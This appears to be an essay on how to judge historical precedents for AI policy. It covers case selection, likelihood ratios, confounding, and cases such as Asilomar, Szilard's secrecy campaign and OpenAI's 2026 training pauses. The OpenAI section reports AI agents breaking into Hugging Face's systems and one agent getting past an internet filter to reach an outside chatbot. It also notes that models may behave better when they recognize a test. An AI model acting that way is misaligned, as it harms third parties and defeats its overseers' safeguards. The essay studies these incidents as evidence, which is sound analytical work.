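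Collier and Mahoney suspected that the wider group contained the wrong countries. The theory covered fairly advanced countries building industries for their home market, and exporters at any level of development. Geddes's group of advanced countries seems to leave out three exporters from her East Asian group: Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines. In her data, Chile and Argentina also count as countries where harsh repression went with slow growth. Collier and Mahoney thought instead that powerful labour movements there had helped to bring on economic crises, which then led to both the repression and the slow growth. They expected that adding the three exporters and reclassifying Chile, Argentina and Uruguay would produce a substantial positive correlation between repression and growth.

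We should therefore be less sure of what Geddes found about labour. Her rule still holds, because nobody would have argued about how to classify Chile if it had been left out of the comparison. Collier and Mahoney themselves say that a study of fast growth needs slow-growing countries. They advise researchers to start from the *contrast space*, the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's term for the range of outcomes that makes a question worth asking. Someone who asks why one arms treaty held is thinking of treaties that did not, so those treaties belong in the comparison.

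They also defend studies that look only at successes. Such studies can turn up explanations nobody had thought of, and they can rule out a supposed requirement. If plants in one of the five safer countries had improved without a reporting office, an office could not be necessary for improvement.

Another dispute concerns how widely a theory is meant to apply. In *States and Social Revolutions*, Theda Skocpol studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, along with a few contrasting cases. She argued that a foreign military threat can set off a revolution in a country where the upper class is strong enough to block the state's reforms and peasant villages run their own affairs. Geddes tested the part about military threats on nine Latin American countries that she judged to meet both conditions. She counted a threat only when a country lost a war and also suffered invasion or lost territory,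 and she allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow. She found eight such defeats, and only Bolivia's in 1935 was followed by a revolution in that time, in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.

The political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon pointed out that Geddes's data, despite seven defeats without a revolution, fit a probabilistic reading of Skocpol's theory, in which a threat makes revolution more likely but not certain. A rough count supports him. Nine countries over about 165 years of independence give 74 periods of twenty years. Eight of these followed a defeat, and one of the eight (12.5%) contained a revolution. The other 66 contained two revolutions, or 3%. On this count revolution was about four times as likely after a defeat, but the numbers are tiny. Even if defeats made no difference, a 3% rate would produce at least one revolution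 in eight periods about 22% of the time.

To judge a safety measure by precedent, we need to know how often the good outcome occurred with the measure and how often it occurred without it. One treaty's success or failure, for example, does not show whether treaties of that kind work.

Collier and Mahoney objected to this test for a different reason. Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies and had expressly excluded Mexico in 1910 and Bolivia in 1952, so Geddes had tested it on countries it was never meant to cover. Limits like Skocpol's are fair when an author sets them for stated reasons before looking at the failures. An advocate who decides that a treaty was "a different kind of treaty" only after learning that it collapsed is again selecting cases by their outcome.

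### What a search does to the evidence

Once we have decided which cases belong together, we can calculate how much weaker a success is as evidence when someone searched for it. Suppose an advocate of an AI treaty cites an arms control treaty that succeeded. On an optimistic hypothesis, treaties of this type succeed 60% of the time, and on a pessimistic one, 20%. We start out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely.

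If the advocate picked one treaty at random and it succeeded, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, which raises our belief in the optimistic hypothesis from 50% to 75%.

Now suppose she examined ten independent treaties, looking for a success to report. She will find at least one unless all ten failed, so the probability that she has something to report is

1 − 0.4^10 = 0.9999 on the optimistic hypothesis

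1 − 0.8^10 = 0.893 on the pessimistic hypothesis

The likelihood ratio is only 1.12, which raises our belief to just 53%. She was very likely to find a success under either hypothesis, so her finding one barely helps us judge which is true.

| Treaties searched | Likelihood ratio of one reported success | Belief in the optimistic hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 75% |
| 2 | 2.33 | 70% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 66% |
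| 5 | 1.47 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 53% |
| 20 | 1.01 | 50% |

A full report of the same search could point the other way. Suppose three of the ten treaties succeeded and seven failed. Each success multiplies the ratio by 3, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4 / 0.8, or one half:

3^3 × (1/2)^7 = 27 / 128 = 0.21

The full tally favours the pessimistic hypothesis by nearly 5 to 1, which lowers our belief in the optimistic one to 17%. The advocate could describe one of the three successes accurately and still leave her readers believing the wrong hypothesis. With these success rates, the tally would favour the optimistic hypothesis only if at least four of the ten treaties succeeded.

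She could fix much of this problem by saying how many treaties she examined. If she examined them in random order and stopped at the first success, each earlier failure halves the ratio, from 3 if the first treaty succeeded to 1.5 if it was the second and 0.75 if it was the third. A reader who learns that the cited treaty was the third she examined should become slightly more pessimistic.

Often nobody knows how many cases were searched, because many people each searched some of them. If ten analysts each study one treaty, and only those who find a success write about it, a reader of one article is in almost the same position as if one analyst had searched all ten for a favourable case. This is true even though none of the analysts was looking for one.

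Searching for a successful case doesn't weaken the claim that a measure is possible, because one success is enough to show that. The arithmetic also assumes that the cases are independent. If the ten treaties all depended on the same improvement in relations between two superpowers, they may have succeeded or failed together, and the search covered fewer than ten separate chances of a success.

Choosing cases at random avoids systematic bias, but it works badly when there are very few cases. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, had a computer draw random samples from a population whose members scored between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. It drew 500 samples of 1,000 cases and 500 samples of five. The sample averages centred on 0.499 for the large samples and 0.508 for the small ones, so neither size was biased. But the averages had a standard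 deviation of 0.009 for the large samples and 0.128 for the small ones, so many of the small samples represented the population poorly.

Choosing cases at random avoids biasing the likelihood ratio, but a handful of random cases may still be unusual. Seawright and Gerring recommend choosing a few cases deliberately, based on how each compares with the whole population. A *typical* case lies close to the general pattern, so it is useful for checking how a cause is supposed to work. *Diverse* cases cover the range of causes or outcomes, which for arms control might mean at least one treaty that held and one that collapsed. For open-ended exploration, they recommend an *extreme* case, such as the most successful treaty ever signed. All of these methods require some knowledge of the population, so an advocate who knows only one treaty cannot tell whether it is typical or extreme.

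### How favourable cases reach the reader

Bias from advocacy is the easiest to allow for, because readers usually know which side an advocate is on. They can expect a lawyer for a company that wants lighter rules to cite lightly regulated industries that did well, and a campaigner for a ban to cite bans that held.

Even researchers with no stake in the answer can end up studying too many successes. Seawright and Gerring note that scholars often choose cases for practical reasons, such as time, money and access, or because a case is already prominent. A successful agency is easier to study because it keeps archives and employs people who remember how it began. Spectacular failures also attract historians, but a measure that made no difference may leave little to study.

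Publication also favours successes, because journal editors tend to find a measure that worked more interesting than one that did nothing. The same problem occurs in machine-learning research. Suppose twenty teams test a useless measure, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If only positive results are published, readers may see one success and none of the nineteen failures.

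Advocates also prefer the most impressive success they can find, and that creates a problem even when the measure really works. Suppose ten countries set up reporting offices for chemical plants, and each office truly lowers serious accidents by 10%. Luck moves each country's figure up or down as well, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the luck follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the best of ten results lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The most successful country will therefore show a fall of about

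10 + 1.54 × 15 = 33%

An advocate who cites that country will report an effect more than three times too large. A country that copies its office should expect a fall of 10%. The successful country should expect the same over the next ten years, because its luck is unlikely to repeat. Extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which is called *regression to the mean*.

Some offices may really be better than others, in which case part of the best country's lead is genuine. If s is the share of the variation between countries that comes from real differences, then, assuming real differences also follow a normal distribution,

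expected true effect = average effect + s × (observed effect − average effect)

Suppose the average fall is 10%, s is 0.3 and one country's accidents fell by 50%. The best estimate of the fall its office achieved is 10 + 0.3 × (50 − 10) = 22%, less than half the recorded fall. An advocate who cites only that country gives her readers neither the average nor s, so they cannot make this correction.

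Regression to the mean also misleads people who follow a single country over time. Governments often act after an unusually bad year. If a minister sets up an office after the worst year for accidents on record, the next year will probably be better even if the office does nothing.

The year in which a study ends can mislead in the same way. The economist Albert Hirschman studied inflation in Chile up to 1961. Prices had risen by about 21% a year on average from 1930 to 1959, and by 84% in 1955, but by only 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961. According to Geddes, Hirschman took this as a sign that rival groups were learning that it was futile to fight over shares of national income by pushing prices up. She extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of such learning, because the two years of low inflation had been exceptional. Collier and Mahoney defended Hirschman, who had also written that perhaps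 "nothing is resolved", a sentence Geddes left out when she quoted him. His caution was sensible, since anyone who cited Chile in 1961 as a country that had overcome inflation would soon have had to give up the example.

### Two ways of choosing precedents for AI

Two works on AI governance show how differently researchers can choose their cases. One is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which began when Governor Gavin Newsom asked three experts in September 2024 for advice on governing AI. It draws on history and other kinds of evidence to advise the state about the most capable AI models.

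Bommasani and colleagues' three main historical cases are about harm that earlier action might have reduced. The designers of the internet built it for a small community of trusted users, and its security flaws persisted after it opened to everyone. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. Energy companies modelled global warming accurately while telling the public that the science was uncertain. Pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts follow under the heading "Brief Examples of Positive Outcomes".

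To make its comparisons rigorous, the paper concentrates on moments when regulation could have changed the result. That makes sense for studying how early decisions matter, but it cannot show how often they matter, because it leaves out the moments when regulation would have changed nothing.

The six cases also leave out some combinations of regulation and outcome. In three, weak or late oversight went with serious harm, and in the other three, regulation went with a good result. None is mainly about strict regulation that failed, or about a lightly regulated technology that turned out well. The internet comes closest to a lightly regulated success. Bommasani and colleagues credit its early design with enormous benefits as well as lasting security flaws, so an opponent of regulation could cite the same history as a success.

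How much the choice of case matters depends on the conclusion. Bommasani and colleagues write that "technology can thrive under a regulated environment", and one regulated technology that thrived is enough to support that. But they attach conditions, including that a rule should not interfere with the technology's beneficial use. Seat belts meet this condition, because a car with seat belts still takes people where they want to go. To learn whether the condition affects which technologies thrive, we would also have to look at regulated technologies that did not thrive and see whether their rules interfered with beneficial use.

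Bommasani and colleagues are careful in other respects. They say that no two cases of technological change are entirely parallel, that AI companies may not share the motives of tobacco companies, and that AI is changing far faster than cars did. They also say they kept the positive examples short because the lessons took less space, not because good outcomes are less likely. We cannot estimate how likely good outcomes are from three hand-picked examples.

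Loke chose the cases for a smaller project, *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021), before judging how well they had turned out. Loke looked for occasions when scientists or companies had restrained themselves with little government involvement, collected twenty leads from web searches, the literature and colleagues, and spent one to two hours on each. Loke rated each lead 1, 3 or 5 on whether private actors led the effort, whether it dealt with harm to third parties, and whether it concerned a technology. The first and third ratings counted double.

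Seven efforts seemed similar enough to AI development, but Loke dropped one, the creation of the Air Commerce Act, for lack of information. The remaining six include the two that Loke considered the most successful: the Asilomar conference, and a campaign in 1939 and 1940 by the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany. But they also include unsuccessful efforts in nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

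Because Loke included the failures, readers can compare them with the successes and check what the successes had in common. Events had made the danger look real before both Szilard's campaign and Asilomar, but largely not in nanotechnology. Journals and other gatekeepers supported both successes, but not the synthetic biologists. Fear of government regulation helped bring about Asilomar but seems to have played no part in Szilard's campaign, so success cannot require it. Loke warns that the ratings are subjective, that many of the cases come from biotechnology, and that it is hard to say how much each factor mattered.

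The study still selects cases by their outcome, though a different one, because all six are efforts that somebody made. Loke asks what makes self-governance more likely to *occur*, and answering that would also require fields where scientists saw a danger and did nothing. The six cases are better evidence about why some efforts succeed and others fail.

They also show how much a tally can depend on the definition of success. The treaty example used two hypotheses, an optimistic one with a success rate of 60% and a pessimistic one with a rate of 20%. If only Szilard's campaign and Asilomar count as successes, the likelihood ratio for two successes in six is 3^2 × (1/2)^4 = 0.56, which mildly favours the pessimistic hypothesis. But companies that make synthetic DNA also agreed on standards for screening their orders and customers. If that agreement counts as a success, the ratio for three in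 six is 3^3 × (1/2)^3 = 3.4, which favours the optimistic hypothesis. Anyone making such a tally should therefore decide what counts as success before looking at the results.

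## Whether the measure caused the success

Loke rated the Asilomar conference and Leo Szilard's campaign for nuclear secrecy as the most successful of six attempts at self-governance. Genetic engineering caused no epidemic, and Germany never built an atomic bomb. Both outcomes might have occurred without the scientists' efforts, so an advocate who cites either case also has to show that those efforts caused the outcome.

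Deciding whether the measure caused the success requires judging the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened in the same case without the measure. Suppose a country had 40 serious accidents a year at its chemical plants when it set up a reporting office, and 20 a year a decade later. If it would have had 25 by then without the office, the office was preventing 5 accidents a year, not the full drop of 20. Researchers can count the 20 accidents that happened, but they have to estimate the 25.

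### How a measure gets credit it did not earn

A *confounder* is a factor that influences both whether people adopt a measure and how things turn out. Fear after a deadly explosion, for example, might lead a parliament to set up a reporting office and plant owners to replace their oldest equipment. Accidents then fall because of the new equipment, but people credit the office.

In this invented example, 100 regions decide whether to set up an office, and the offices have no effect at all.

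| Regions | With an office | Of these, accidents halved | Without an office | Of these, accidents halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recently had a disaster | 40 | 28 (70%) | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| No recent disaster | 10 | 2 (20%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| All regions | 50 | 30 (60%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |

Regions with an office did twice as well overall, but only because most of them had recently had a disaster. Of the 30 successful regions with an office, 28 had recently had a disaster, so an advocate who cites one of the 30 will almost certainly cite one of those 28.

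Confounding differs from coincidence, in which things improve for a reason unrelated to the decision to adopt the measure. For example, cheap imports might have closed the oldest plants in the same decade. Looking at more cases usually reveals a coincidence, because imports will not close the plants every time a country opens an office, but it may not reveal a confounder. If governments usually set up offices after disasters, the offices will keep looking successful across countries, even if they had no effect.

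The improvement can also lead to the measure, which is called *reverse causation*. Firms with many near misses to hide may oppose a reporting office until accidents are already falling. The office then opens, accidents keep falling, and people assume the fall began with the opening. Yearly accident figures from before the office opened would show that it began earlier.

Confounding, coincidence and reverse causation all lower the likelihood ratio of a success.

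### Asilomar, 1974 to 1976

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history, recounts that cancer researcher Robert Pollack warned that the bacteria might carry cancer-causing DNA into the human population. Berg was indignant, but he gave up that part of the work. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a much simpler way of making *recombinant DNA*, DNA joined from different organisms. Berg then began getting calls from scientists who wanted materials for alarming experiments and had not thought about the dangers.

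In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might produce antibiotic-resistant, toxic or cancer-causing organisms. Nobody could enforce this moratorium, but Berg (2004) says in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed it. In February 1975 more than 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar, California. They agreed to resume research under four levels of precaution and to keep putting off the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American work, adopted interim rules based on this agreement almost immediately and issued its official guidelines on 23 June 1976.

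Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that the guidelines "have proved remarkably effective". Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* repeats this verdict and adds that geneticists have since worked without any major reported incident. It offers the biotechnology industry as a model for AI. The introduction printed above Berg's essay similarly claims that the meeting's standards let geneticists push research to its limits without endangering public health.

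### A hazard that was barely there

Berg also gives the best reason to doubt that the guidelines prevented any harm. In his 2004 article, he recalls that some scientists in the 1970s thought recombinant DNA posed no risk at all, and he says the overwhelming assessment by 2004 was that they were right. Researchers had by then done hundreds of millions of experiments without incident. Berg (1995) gave the same assessment when there had been only millions of experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the guidelines an effective way of avoiding potential problems, then explains that within a few years experience showed the dangers to be minimal.

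If the dangers were minimal, the guidelines had little to prevent. The organisms' harmlessness would then be a coincidence rather than a confounder, because nobody knew about it in 1975 and it could not have led anyone to adopt the guidelines.

We can estimate how much the quiet record was worth as evidence before anyone knew about the hazard. Suppose an observer in 1975 gave a 10% chance that the hazard was real. If it was real, she gave an 80% chance of avoiding an outbreak with effective guidelines and a 30% chance with useless ones. If it was not real, no outbreak could happen. The probability of a quiet record is then

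0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if the guidelines were effective

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93 if they were useless

The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.93, or about 1.05. If she began at 50%, the absence of outbreaks raises her confidence that the guidelines worked only to 51%. Her confidence that the hazard was real falls from 10% to below 6%. The outbreak-free record was much better evidence that the organisms were harmless than that the guidelines worked. Once she knows the organisms were harmless, the ratio is exactly 1.

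The NIH later removed most of the restrictions, which provides another check on whether they had prevented harm. By January 1980 it had put nearly all experiments at the lowest level of precaution, and in 1981 it made the guidelines voluntary. If strict rules had been preventing outbreaks, some should have followed, but Berg knows of no documented public health hazard from the technology. The check is imperfect because the NIH relaxed the rules in response to the good safety record, so the looser rules did not produce that record. In February 1978 Berg drafted a letter reporting more than 250 studies with no sign of harm, and the NIH loosened its guidelines by the end of that year.

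Laboratory habits that predated the guidelines may also have made the organisms fairly safe. In the 1960s and early 1970s, most laboratories used a strain of *E. coli* called K12. Scientists generally believed that K12 could no longer live outside laboratory cultures (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Critics still worried that it might pass new genes to the strain in the human gut.

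### What Grace's investigation found

Katja Grace examined the episode for MIRI to learn whether it was the success that people cite. She drew on the written history and on interviews with Berg, his fellow organizer David Baltimore, and the Harvard geneticist George Church, who did not attend. MIRI cautions that nobody independently checked her conclusions.

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) finds that the scientists largely achieved their immediate goals. Laboratories observed the moratorium, the meeting produced recommendations, and researchers followed the guidelines. Grace adds that this is perhaps to be expected, because she was looking at actions chosen afterwards for their importance. She concludes that the conference probably averted no dangers, since there were close to none to avert. Experts still disagree about whether scientists should have known this in 1975.

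Grace found better evidence that the conference improved everyday laboratory safety. The new technique had attracted biochemists with no training in handling dangerous microbes, who sucked liquids into tubes by mouth and poured gallons of culture down the drain. Berg told her that the guidelines forced these biochemists to learn safer procedures. This is the easiest effect to believe because we can see each step, from careless habits to rules to better habits. But the evidence depends partly on the memory of Berg, who helped write the rules, and he would not claim that they saved lives.

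She then asked what would have happened if the organisms had been dangerous. The precautions would have helped somewhat, but the *E. coli* that scientists had bred to be unable to survive in the wild turned out to be hardier than they believed. The value of halving the risk also depends on how much harm an escape would do. Suppose precautions halve the rate of escapes from about one a month. If an escape causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions remove half the harm, but if the first escape destroys civilization, they delay that by about a month.

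Grace also considered whether the scientists could have stopped the work altogether if it had looked too dangerous. They ruled out a few experiments, which suggests they could have ruled out more. But many of them wanted to get back to their research and keep outsiders from regulating it, and a significant minority thought nobody should ever restrict science. A successful pause of several months is weak evidence that the same people would have accepted a permanent one.

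### Why the scientists complied

The guidelines might still be a useful precedent for getting researchers to obey a safety rule, whether or not the rule was needed. There is strong evidence that researchers obeyed the guidelines, but it is hard to tell what made them do so.

Martin Rees, the British astronomer, suspects that the field's small size made a voluntary agreement easier to reach. Many of the scientists also feared that legislators would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. On the last evening of the conference, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained who might have to pay if the research hurt anyone. Berg recalled that some scientists "blanched", and he believes the lawyers changed the outcome dramatically. The participants approved recommendations the next day.

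The field's small size and the fear of legislation are confounders. Both made scientists more likely to adopt the moratorium and the guidelines, and both gave them reasons to be careful even without rules. The politics of the time had the same effects. Peterson describes fierce argument during the Vietnam War about the role of science in society, when many researchers felt they owed the public an account of their work.

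Money only partly explains why people followed the guidelines. Scientists who took NIH funds had to follow them, which must have helped. But everyone had also observed the moratorium, which carried no funding penalty, and private companies followed the guidelines although the NIH could not compel them. Grace attributes the companies' behaviour to social pressure in one passage and to commercial incentives in another. These explanations lead to different predictions about a company under strong pressure to compete, and the Asilomar record is not enough to tell which is right.

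### Safety or scientific self-rule

Berg lists the public's trust first among the scientists' achievements, and he also counts avoiding restrictive national legislation as a benefit. An advocate who calls Asilomar a success may therefore mean that nobody got hurt, or that scientists kept control of their own field.

Critics regard the second of these outcomes as a fault. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, draw on a long line of scholars who object that Asilomar confined the discussion to technical experts and technical risks. One of them, Ben Hurlbut, argues that a technology should be shaped by a shared idea of the public good, not only by the people who stand to profit from it. Berg replies that journalists made up more than a tenth of the participants and were free to criticize what they saw. Their presence opened the meeting to public scrutiny but did not give the public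 a vote.

Blue and Hogan apply the criticism to AI. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held an invitation-only meeting at the same conference centre and produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. Blue and Hogan argue that borrowing the Asilomar model restricted public engagement, strengthened industry's control over AI governance, and promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. They also note that geneticists stopped work before their meeting, to give experts time to meet, whereas the institute called for a six-month pause in March 2023, years after it had published its principles.

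This criticism matters when an advocate cites the absence of epidemics to argue that AI companies should regulate themselves, because she is using evidence about safety to support a conclusion about who should make the rules. The criticism doesn't address whether the 1976 guidelines made laboratories safer.

It is uncertain whether Asilomar kept legislation away, though admirers and critics mostly agree that it did and disagree about whether that was good. The conference may have helped provoke the threat of legislation that it is credited with averting. Distillations reports that the issue became a national debate after journalists covered the conference. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month halt on experiments and later passed the first local law on the subject. By 1978, members of Congress had introduced 16 bills.

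The bills failed for other reasons too. Scientists lobbied against them, and the disasters people feared did not happen. Senator Edward Kennedy eventually withdrew support for his own bill. Two scientists who lived through these events disagree about what would have happened if scientists had not acted. Baltimore thinks "things would have been a lot worse", but James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called the affair a "tactical mistake".

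### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, became public knowledge early in 1939. Szilard realized that a bomb might be possible if each split released more than one neutron on average, because those neutrons could split further nuclei in a chain reaction. He asked physicists not to publish on the subject so that Germany would not learn of it.

The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard had modest success. Szilard persuaded American, British and Danish scientists, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused. Joliot-Curie published a measurement of 3.5 neutrons per fission, higher than the 2.5 that physicists now accept, and remarked that chain reactions seemed possible.

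According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes Grace's study of the whole campaign, Szilard got physicists to withhold many sensitive results and on balance probably slowed the German project. But this may not have mattered much, because the German project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. Hatz says Grace found the campaign to be at best a limited or ambiguous success. Loke rates it more generously, but both ratings can be right, since Szilard did change what physicists published, even if this may have had little effect on who built a bomb.

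Joliot-Curie did not agree to secrecy, and according to MIRI, his paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. If so, secrecy could have delayed those programmes. But Europe was close to war at the time, which would have made governments more interested in weapons whatever physics journals published.

Wellerstein thinks the campaign's most important effect was one Szilard did not foresee. It produced the first serious system for reviewing physics papers for security, which gradually grew into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. The physicists had expected their restrictions to be temporary. Ord found that Soviet spies got through the later secrecy.

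A more famous part of Szilard's story shows how historians can judge a counterfactual in a single case. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter about the possibility of atomic bombs, and Roosevelt set up an advisory committee on uranium. Many accounts treat the letter as the start of the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein traced the events one by one and found that the letter did not lead directly to the project. By about 1941 American officials thought a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort. A British report that year reached the opposite conclusion, but the committee's chairman did not pass it on. A British envoy then bypassed him and convinced Vannevar Bush, a senior science administrator, that a bomb was worth pursuing. Bush took control of the research and sped it up.

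The decisive push therefore came from Britain, not from the committee that the letter had created. Wellerstein also notes that a naval laboratory was already looking into fission, and he suspects that another part of the government would soon have set up something like the committee. He concludes that the bomb would have arrived at about the same time without the letter, though he calls this speculative.

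He also says the popular version survives because writers enjoy a lone visionary who changes history and tend to leave out the visionary's errors. After many retellings, an account of a precedent probably omits some of the other possible causes of its success. Retelling also hides the role of chance. Ord (2022) warns that developing a world-changing technology is partly a matter of luck and might not turn out the same way twice.

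### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

People on both sides of the debate over whether AI companies should slow down now have a more recent case to cite. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered its likely role on 20 July.

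*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describe the company's response. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

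On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), names the 20 September incident as the trigger. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), instead connects the pause with incidents over the summer.

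OpenAI paused training in August and had another incident 23 days after restarting. An opponent of pauses could take this as evidence that pausing fails, while a supporter could conclude that pausing works and that OpenAI should have waited longer. They are talking about different effects. A pause prevents incidents while it lasts because the paused models are not running, and nobody disputes that. The useful question is whether it makes training safer afterwards by giving engineers time to improve the safeguards.

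The numbers are too small to show whether the measure caused the success. Suppose that such incidents happened at random about once every ten weeks before the pause. Two weeks without an incident would then have an 82% chance even if the pause prevented nothing, so they are only 1.22 times as likely under a pause that prevents every incident as under one that prevents none. At the old rate, the chance of at least one incident in the 23 days after the restart was 28%. If the August work had halved the rate, the chance was 15%. The September incident is therefore evidence against a halving, but by less than 2 to 1, and only if everything else stayed the same.

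Several other things probably changed too. OpenAI was tightening its controls over the same weeks, so even a clear improvement might have come from the controls rather than from stopping. If safeguards halve the risk per agent but the company then runs twice as many agents, incidents will be as frequent as before and the safeguards will look useless. A newer, more capable model could hide an improvement in the same way.

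The alarm over Hugging Face is a likely confounder. It prompted the pause, and it also gave engineers a reason to search their records more closely. When they do, they find more incidents, including old ones, so the number of recorded incidents can rise even as the systems get safer. Incidents can also be discovered some time after they happen. OpenAI took a week to discover its likely role in the July attack, so a period with few known incidents may not have been fully investigated yet.

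Incidents also cause companies to pause training, so pauses will always occur close to incidents, even if every pause helps. Companies tend to pause after an unusually bad period, and the weeks that follow would usually be better anyway because of regression to the mean, which makes pauses look more effective than they are.

OpenAI could make the record much more informative by publishing:

- how many agents ran each week, for how long and with what access to the internet, so that outsiders can calculate incidents per hour of use;
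- every attempt to get past a safeguard, including the blocked ones, which are probably more common than escapes and so easier to count;
- when each incident happened, when someone noticed it, and how hard staff were looking at the time;
- which training runs the August pause covered, and whether the run of 20 September was one of them;
- the date on which each new safeguard came into use.

Testing the same models with the old and new safeguards would help separate the safeguards' effect from that of a newer model, although a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Other companies could serve as a comparison group, but Anthropic, a rival developer, is a poor choice because it also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

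OpenAI could get better evidence from how it resumes training than from the pause itself. It could restart comparable training runs in stages, in random order, with the new safeguards in place each time. If it also introduced the safeguards one at a time, it could more easily trace a change in the rate of blocked attempts to a particular safeguard.

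## Testing a precedent against failed cases

Nobody can assign treaties to weapons at random, the way OpenAI could restart its training runs in random order. To find out whether a treaty or a reporting office caused a good outcome, we have to compare it with the other historical cases available, and the failures are often the most useful.

A *negative case* is one where success was possible but did not happen. A *comparison group* consists of cases that did not receive the measure but otherwise resemble those that did. If a country opened a reporting office and accidents did not fall, it is a negative case, but it is not part of the comparison group because it had an office. The comparison group would include a similar country that became safer without an office, even though that country succeeded.

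### The four-cell table

Every case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it had the measure and whether it succeeded. Suppose twenty countries with large chemical industries divide up like this:

| | Accidents halved | Accidents did not halve |
|---|---|---|
| Had a reporting office | 6 | 4 |
| Had no office | 4 | 6 |

An advocate will usually cite one of the six countries that had an office and succeeded. The other three cells each add something that those six cannot:

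- The four countries that had an office and saw no improvement show how often the measure disappoints. If there were 24 of them, only 20% of the countries with an office would have succeeded, and having one would look worse than doing nothing.
- The four countries that improved without an office show that an office isn't necessary. They also help us estimate what would have happened anyway.
- The six countries that had no office and did not improve are easy to forget, because few people study a country where nothing was done and nothing changed. Without them, we could not tell whether the four improvements without an office were four out of five or four out of five hundred.

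The success rate is 60% with an office and 40% without. The 40% estimates the probability of success when the measure does nothing, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Confounders and luck can distort both rates. If offices had no effect and ten of the twenty countries were going to improve anyway, countries with an office would do at least this well by chance about 33% of the time.

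### When a failure counts

In *The Possibility Principle* (2004), James Mahoney and Gary Goertz argue that a failure is informative only where success was possible. They count a case as relevant if at least one of the causes in the theory would lead us to expect the outcome there, unless the case has a feature already known to rule the outcome out.

Irrelevant cases can badly distort a comparison. Suppose a supporter of reporting offices adds thirty countries that have no office and almost no chemical industry. These countries had no serious accidents to halve, so they all count as failures, and the success rate without an office falls from 40% to 10%. The 60% success rate with an office is now six times as high, although nobody has learned anything about offices. An opponent could add twenty countries that formally opened an office but have no chemical plants, which would lower the success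 rate with an office from 60% to 20%.

The possibility of success is also a matter of degree. Suppose an effective office would raise a country's chance of success from 10% to 80%. A failure there has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.22, which is substantial evidence that the office was not effective. In a country at war, an effective office might raise the chance only from 1% to 2%. A failure there has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.99, or 0.99, which is almost no evidence against the office.

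The principle is easy to abuse, because a campaigner can always claim that a treaty she supported collapsed because it never had a chance. She should have evidence for this besides the collapse itself, and she should check whether any treaty succeeded under the same conditions, which would show that success was possible.

Mahoney and Goertz wrote about failures, but successes need a similar check. A ban on a weapon that nobody wants will succeed whether or not the ban has any effect.

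### Mill's methods

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill described two ways of comparing cases. In the *method of agreement*, a researcher collects cases with the same outcome and looks for the one circumstance they share. In the *method of difference*, she compares a success with a failure that matches it in every circumstance but one, and concludes that the one that differs is the cause or an indispensable part of it.

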